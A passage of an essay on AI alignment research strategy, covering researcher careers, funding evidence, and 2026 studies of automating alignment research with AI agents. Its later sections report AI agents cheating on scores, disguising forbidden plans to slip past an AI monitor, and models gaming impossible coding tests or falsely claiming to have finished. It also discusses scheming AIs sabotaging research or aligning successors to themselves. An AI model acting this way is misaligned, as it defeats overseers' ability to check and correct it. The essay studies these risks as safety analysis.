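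Wentworth later explained that he meant physicists' knowledge more than their intelligence. He said people usually find a way into the hard part by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools that work there, so it helps to know a wide range of applied mathematics. He thought most people could learn this alone if they stayed motivated. One commenter instead emphasized a willingness to remain confused, and pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went for years without publishable results on their main questions. On either view, a physics degree would not necessarily be enough.

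A doctoral student in physics wrote that he wanted to help but did not know how. His only lead was to apply to MATS, but he thought it would probably lead him into streetlight research. Wentworth wanted to attract people like him, but his post may also have given them a reason to avoid the easiest way into the field.

### The opposite path

A more optimistic view is that accessible problems bring people into the field, where they learn how to do research, and some go on to harder problems. One commenter on Wentworth's post said that all newcomers are useless but not all of them remain newcomers. On this view, Wentworth is wrong to think the field is in decline, because it just has many beginners.

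Even Benson-Tilsen, who advises most people not to attempt the hard part, broadly accepts that in science generally, work on easier problems eventually leads to the hard ones. He thinks the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working on one tractable problem after another. But he expects this to take far too long, because there is a deadline and because the solution needs ideas about minds that nobody has had yet.

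Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback before founding ARC, is the best-known example of a researcher who moved from easier work to hard problems, but he had chosen the easier problem as a step towards the hard part. Examples of the opposite move are just as easy to find. Stuart Armstrong turned from philosophy and mathematics to experiments, and Nanda's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering. Famous careers can't show what usually happens to people attracted by accessible problems.

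There is good evidence that people are entering technical AI safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 300 people worked on it full-time in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, so at least half of those working in 2025 must have started within the previous three years. The number working on other aspects of AI safety, such as policy, rose much faster, from about 100 to 500. Some of these people may have given up on technical problems, while others never worked on one, and the estimate doesn't distinguish the two groups.

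The evidence on training is fairly good too. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that mentors thought 77 per cent of the trainees they assessed could write a paper for a leading conference within a year, and that 41 per cent could get an offer from an AI safety team. These are predictions by people who had invested time in the trainees. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, three quarters of the people who stayed on for a second phase published something, even if only a forum post or some code, and 57 per cent of those who published had work accepted by a conference.

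Nobody seems to have measured whether people move on to harder problems. The extension report comes closest. Within five months, 61 per cent of the people it covers were working full-time on AI safety. A third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were studying for a doctorate, 6 per cent had joined technical safety organizations and 17 per cent had no job yet. These categories describe employment, and a person doing independent research might be working on easy or hard problems.

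Independent researchers usually need a new grant every few months or years. Trainees from the winter programme said the biggest obstacles still facing them were their publication record and funding, both of which Bob had and Alice lacked. This is the best evidence for Wentworth's selection model in any of these reports, though the trainees were describing obstacles to a career in AI safety generally, not to any particular subject within it.

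### Counting people by subject

Far more people adjust current models' outputs than work on theory, which at first looks like evidence for Wentworth. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists the assumptions behind the larger group's work, including that models' abilities will improve smoothly, that models won't form hidden goals, and that they will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. Soares and Hubinger think the danger lies in cases where these assumptions fail.

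Other subjects fall in between. The same review estimates that 10 to 50 people work on removing dangerous knowledge from models and 30 to 60 on the goal-directed interpretability that Nanda's team recommends. It also estimates that more than 500 work on adjusting current models' outputs. That would be almost all of the 600 technical researchers in the field growth analysis, so the two counts must cover different groups of people.

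Many of these researchers work for AI companies. The review estimates that, among the leading ones, safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at the company with the largest share and less than 1 per cent at the one with the smallest. It doesn't report how many of those people work on the hard part, under any definition.

Training programmes may also have shifted away from theory. A commenter found that a later round of MATS listed five mentors under "agency", of whom only two, including Ngo, studied what agency is. The commenter recalled that an early round, with fewer mentors overall, had six such mentors, including Wentworth, Kosoy, Soares and Armstrong. The drop fits the selection model, since newcomers who wanted to work on theory had fewer people to learn from, but it may just reflect Soares's change of career and the arrival of many new mentors from companies.

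Headcounts can't decide between the two accounts, because both predict that most people in the field work on easy problems. In the earlier example, 6 people were left on hard problems after three years and 36 on easy ones. Suppose that, besides those who leave the field, 5 per cent of the people on easy problems move to hard ones each year. After three years, about 10 people work on hard problems and 31 on easy ones, so about 76 per cent of the field works on easy problems instead of 85 per cent. A survey could easily miss that difference, but it matters more over time. After five years, 4 or 5 people still work on hard problems, compared with 1 or 2 if nobody moves, and most of those 4 or 5 began with easy ones.

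To measure how often researchers move from easier work to hard problems, somebody would have to follow the same people for at least five years. They could ask everyone who applies to a programme such as MATS which problem they eventually hope to solve, then record every year what they are working on. Because people disagree about which problems are hard, researchers from both camps would need to classify the work without knowing who had done it. The study would also have to follow people who left the field and ask them why, since surveys of active researchers miss them.

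Different people choose easy and hard problems, so simply comparing how the two groups' careers turn out would mislead. It would be more useful to compare applicants who were willing to work with either a theorist or an experimenter, and whom the programme assigned to whichever mentor had room. If the experimenter's trainees were more likely to be working on the hard part five years later, Cotra's side would have strong support. If hardly any of them were, and most of the theorist's trainees had quit, the field would have a recruitment problem that neither side's advice solves.

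An easier version is possible now. The *Shallow review* has come out three times and lists some of the people working on each subject, so a reader could check who changed subjects between editions. This would miss most newcomers, because the lists seldom include them.

### What the streetlight does in an experiment

Economists have studied parts of this problem in other sciences. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), by Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, examines whether accurate information about one project can leave a group worse off. A small example with invented numbers shows how that could happen.

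Suppose five researchers can choose from five projects. One project is worth 10 to everyone who works on it, another is worth 6, and the other three are worth nothing. Each researcher picks a project this year, sees all the results, and picks again next year. If nobody knows at the start what each project is worth, they can each try a different one. On average, each researcher earns 16 / 5 = 3.2 in the first year and 10 in the second, when they all choose the best project, for a total of 13.2.

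Now suppose everyone knows from the start which project is worth 6. If they all choose it in both years, they earn 12 each and never find the better one. A researcher who tries something else in the first year earns 2.5 on average that year. In the second year, the researcher has a one in four chance of moving to the project worth 10 and otherwise returns to the one worth 6, which averages 7. The total is 9.5, or 2.5 less than the researcher would have earned without exploring. Each of the other four gains 1 on average, because they can switch to the better project if the explorer finds it. The group would gain 1.5 from sending one explorer, but nobody has a reason to volunteer.

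Hoelzemann and colleagues tested a theory of this kind in an online experiment where people searched among projects of unknown value. Telling them the true value of one project could reduce their earnings by 17 per cent compared with telling them nothing. It also reduced their chance of finding the best project by 54 per cent. The researchers then looked at genetics, where data on moderately promising genes appeared to delay valuable discoveries by 1.6 years on average. They called that evidence suggestive, which seems right, since scientists may have had other reasons to study those genes.

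The effect depends on how good the visible project is. If the researchers in the example knew instead that one project was worthless, they would avoid it and earn 4 on average in the first year, so the information would help. Streetlighting does harm when the visible project is attractive but not the best available. Wentworth thinks easy alignment work is attractive because it brings grants and jobs, while Kwa thinks much of it is among the best work available. The experiment therefore doesn't settle their disagreement.

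In the experiment, everybody could see the value of the best project once one participant found it, but Yudkowsky doubts that the alignment field would recognize a real advance. If he is right, other researchers would not copy the explorer, and exploring would help the group less than it did in the experiment unless people first got better at judging the results.

### The price of changing direction

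The optimistic account depends on people moving from easy problems to hard ones, and in other sciences changing direction is expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which usually lets scientists propose their own projects but sometimes invites applications on a topic it has chosen. Myers compared these topics with what scientists had already published, and estimated how much money it took to attract people whose earlier work was further away. Getting a scientist to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount. But more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, which may have more than made up for the cost.

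The *Shallow review* quotes a similar observation by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about his own staff. He says he rarely gets to decide what anybody works on, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". An alignment researcher who changes topic doesn't have to replace laboratory equipment, as a biologist might. But the skills that make somebody good at training large models are not the ones that Wentworth thinks the hard part requires, so a person who spends five years on tractable problems may have to start almost from the beginning.

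If it is hard to move researchers to other problems later, where they start matters more, and funders influence that. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people more than projects. It gives them five years, reviews them leniently the first time, and lets them change course. Typical NIH grants are shorter, specify the work in advance, and are hard to renew after a failure. The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and compared them with several hundred who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on the NIH.

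HHMI's support increased the number of papers its scientists published by an estimated 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent in their field by an estimated 96 per cent. The scientists also took up more unfamiliar topics, and published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than their least successful paper from before their appointment. We would expect more successes and more failures if they were taking bigger risks.

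HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random. The economists weighted the comparison group to resemble the appointees before their appointment, but HHMI may have spotted promise that doesn't show in a publication record. It also pays generously, so some of the difference may come from money rather than patience. Still, the comparison is directly relevant to Alice, who had a few months. An HHMI scientist in her position would have had several more years to find out whether the problem was impossible or she had not yet understood it.

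Funders of alignment research can't simply copy HHMI's approach. HHMI picks people who have already done excellent work, while at least half of alignment researchers are new and have little work to show. A commenter on Wentworth's post raised the same difficulty: if good work on the hard part shows no results for years, funders can hardly tell which of the people without results to support. The study's measures wouldn't work here either, because citations favor the popular research that Wentworth distrusts.

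Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers (2022) argue in *Funding Risky Research* that funders are likely to be too cautious even when they can judge the work. Agencies need successes to show to governments, reviewers look for reassuring early results, and scientists who expect this propose safer projects. Franzoni and colleagues cite the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. Katalin Karikó, whose research made the vaccines possible, repeatedly failed to get grants for it in the 1990s and won a Nobel Prize in 2023. One case doesn't show how often reviewers turn down good ideas, since most rejected projects never get another chance to succeed.

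Veugelers, Stephan and Jian Wang found more systematic evidence at the European Research Council, which the European Union set up partly to fund risky research with large possible gains. Applicants whose earlier papers were highly novel, meaning they combined existing knowledge in unusual ways, were less likely to win a grant than other applicants, especially early in their careers. Wentworth's proposal to recruit physicists would therefore need funders who will pay people with no record in alignment for more than a few months while they have nothing to publish.

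## Leaving the hard part to AI researchers

Some alignment researchers think the best use of present effort is to align AI systems just capable enough to do alignment research, and then let those systems take on the hard part. They prefer this to recruiting more human researchers.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out this plan with two colleagues in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They admitted that nobody knew a way to align AI that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought finding one would be very difficult. They proposed a smaller goal, an AI that could do alignment research faster and better than people. It would need human-level ability only in the relevant subjects, so they expected it to be easier to align than a general-purpose AI or one much smarter than people. People would spend more and more of their time reviewing the AI's research, which Leike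 and his colleagues believed was much easier than producing it. Eventually the AI would help people align its successors.

In July 2023, OpenAI set a deadline for this plan. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever would build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) now gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, eight months after the team had hoped to finish.

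Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes the argument more precise. He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP", from the start-up phrase "minimum viable product", for an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and may be easier. People might be able to build the MVP on their own but need its help to build the superintelligence. Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking whether humans could solve it alone, and now thinks that was the wrong question.

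He distinguishes this from "hand-off", when people no longer play a meaningful part in making sure the research is safe and good. People could still review an MVP's work and step in when they found a problem.

### Keeping up with faster AI development

The argument is strongest for people who expect powerful AI soon. Carlsmith fears that AI systems will start to speed up AI development while the work of making them safe still depends on a small number of slow humans. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that at today's speed, dangerous AI and the alignment research it requires are both 48 months away. If AI makes AI development five times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in

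48 / 5 = 9.6 months,

when human alignment researchers have done only a fifth of their work. If AI also makes alignment research five times as fast, both are ready together. If it makes alignment research only three times as fast, the research takes 16 months and comes too late, though by much less than it would have without AI help.

Anthropic presents its own work in these terms. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it notes that its models already contribute to building their successors and asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have many more exciting research directions than people to work on them.

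Someone who expects powerful AI decades from now has less reason to rely on this plan, because people might have time to do the research themselves. A long international pause would have the same effect. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on either.

### Ten failures that researchers could measure

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported the most direct test of the plan so far in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built agents from the model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix in small open models. These included deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and answering harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. It could also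 read the other agents' results and build on their code.

The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closed, combined over three to five public tests. The researchers used a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root, so that methods had to improve every test. With invented numbers, a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score

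∛(0.9 × 0.9 × 0) = 0,

whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 per cent. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they kept one test hidden from the agents.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the score on the hidden test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the trained models did better than the untrained model in almost all of the longer simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. When agents tried to improve the score on a single test, the gains did not generalize.

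Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people up to eight hours to propose a method. These people had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. In its summary, Anthropic highlights deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20 per cent. But the agents' best method for deception was only 20 per cent better than the best human idea.

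The researchers say this is not a direct comparison, because the agents could test and revise their methods and the people could not. The scoring made this a bigger handicap, since a human idea that failed to improve one test scored zero and its author could not fix it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so some of their advantage was luck. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for dividing the work. People would choose what to measure, agents would search for methods at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human participants, and people would refine the best methods.

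In a second experiment, closer to Leike's plan, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same kind of automated audit that produced the final scores. The researchers did not test whether the gains would last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

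The blog version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is fairer, because other people had already built tests for every failure in the main experiment.

### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that had no score. The questions came from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed since its training. An agent, also based on Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and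 a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had managed all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues whom the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model, found nothing, and concluded there was nothing to find. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called that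 conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and over about fifteen rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but mixed with minor complaints. The agents added caveats and kept the same approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same faults. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

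Chen and colleagues' agents also ran on Opus 4.8, so the difference between the two results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the model. An agent with a score soon learns that an idea has failed and can try 149 others. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or they had tested it badly.

OpenAI's evidence comes from its own staff. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged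 whether tasks had succeeded, and the company left out those whose outcome was uncertain, so the figures are least informative about research with no clear outcome. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents did, and people still set the priorities and judged the results.

None of this evidence covers research that nobody could check. The ten failures had tests, and experts already knew a good answer to each of the two open questions. The hard part, as Soares or Wentworth describes it, has no tests and no experts who already know a good answer.

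### Whether people could recognize the answer

Wentworth considers this plan the most common way of avoiding the hard part. His comparison with the business owner and her lawyer also applies, because people who don't understand the problem can't tell good work from bad.

Leike relies on his claim that checking research is easier than producing it, which he repeated to 80,000 Hours. One could also argue that if people can't recognize a good solution when an AI proposes it, they couldn't recognize it from a human colleague either, so having people work on the hard part directly would fail too.

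Carlsmith thinks this is only partly right, because people judge research by its source as well as its content. His example is a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Researchers usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they know much less about what an AI is trying to do.

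Carlsmith also thinks that how well people can check research depends on its type. They do best when the goal is to raise a number, as with the ten failures. They do fairly well in ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics can show that an idea is wrong. They do worst at what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, where they can only think and argue. His examples of conceptual research in alignment include ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge and MIRI's logical induction. Anyone with the training can check MIRI's proofs, but not whether the proofs help align an AI.

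So the work that some researchers consider most important is also the work that people are worst at checking. Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of this work, but he is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build an MVP without major conceptual advances. He thinks they should first automate experimental research, which they can check, and then use it to find better ways of checking the rest.

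For example, researchers could take an AI that has never seen some recent results in string theory and see whether physicists from other fields can use it to reproduce them. They could hide subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people spot them. They could also build a simulated civilization and test whether AI systems can predict what happens in it. These are versions of sandwiching, so they need somebody who knows the answer. Carlsmith concedes that such experiments are harder to run in the subjects most like conceptual alignment research.

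Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail even if the AI researchers have no hidden aims. If developers train an AI to produce research that people approve of, the training removes only the mistakes that people notice. An AI can also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a test for hidden aims a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 per cent of cases.

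They worry as much about how people will combine the results. With invented numbers, suppose that a company runs five tests on a new model, and that a model with hidden aims has a 10 per cent chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all five is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

But suppose that all five tests assume the model can't tell when it is being tested, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that this is wrong. If it is wrong, the model passes all five, so the chance of a false pass is at least 5 per cent, or 5,000 times higher, even though nobody made a mistake in any single test. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one AI have done all the research, because the copies share their training and so probably their blind spots.

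Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then relativity persuaded them otherwise. In alignment, people might discover a shared mistake only after they have released the AI.

### Whether AI development would speed up more

An AI that can do alignment research can also do much of AI research, since both involve writing code and running experiments. OpenAI argues that its automated researcher could also work on safety, but warns against assuming that safety will keep pace. It says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time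 for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Chen and colleagues see the same danger in their own method. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test on one processor. Harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and finding them could take many long runs. Alignment research would then keep speeding up, but less than AI development, where success is easier to measure.

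The usual reply is that companies will automate AI development anyway, so refusing to automate alignment research would only leave it further behind. Carlsmith adds that companies have commercial reasons to solve some of the same difficulties, because models that cheat or flatter users are bad at AI research and at business. He admits that this comfort is limited, because a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after a mistake in a safety assessment. The reply also assumes that companies will devote enough of their AI labour to alignment, and none of OpenAI's published figures show what share of its AI labour goes to alignment.

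Slowing down could give people more time to check the work, but a partial slowdown may not achieve much. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for safety reasons in August 2026, the computing power it used for models of that class fell by 59 per cent within a week, but its researchers offset about 85 per cent of the drop by shifting to other models.

### The first AI in the chain

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI helps show that the next one is safe. The plan depends on the first AI having no hidden aims, because an AI with such aims could sabotage the research or, as Hubinger warned, align its successor to itself.

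Later steps can fail as well. With invented numbers, if each generation has an independent 95 per cent chance of correctly assessing the next, the chance that ten assessments in a row are correct is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60 per cent.

Small steps between generations might make each assessment more reliable, but they also mean more assessments.

OpenAI recognized in 2022 that the least capable AI that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use without good alignment, in which case people would get little help from it. Four years later, agents are doing some useful alignment research, and the models behind them are not obviously scheming, which counts in favour of Leike's plan. But these agents mostly improve scores, and the most dangerous stage may come when they can also do conceptual research.

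Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method for another chance at a higher score. A few tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI monitor that approved their code. The researchers could catch them largely because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and they warn that a more determined cheat might not do so. GPT-6 Astra's ability to manipulate its visible reasoning makes that warning more pressing.

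Carlsmith sees three ways to cope with scheming. It might not arise in the AI systems people want to use, people might detect or prevent it, or they might get good research out of a scheming AI anyway. He finds the third quite scary, since people would have to judge the research entirely on its contents. He still sees a real chance of automating alignment research safely, and he thinks even a failed attempt could produce evidence of danger that persuades people to slow down.

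The plan also needs people who understand the hard part. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research to train an AI on and few experts to judge its work. Both are scarcest in theoretical subjects such as ARC's, where an AI could learn from only a handful of people.
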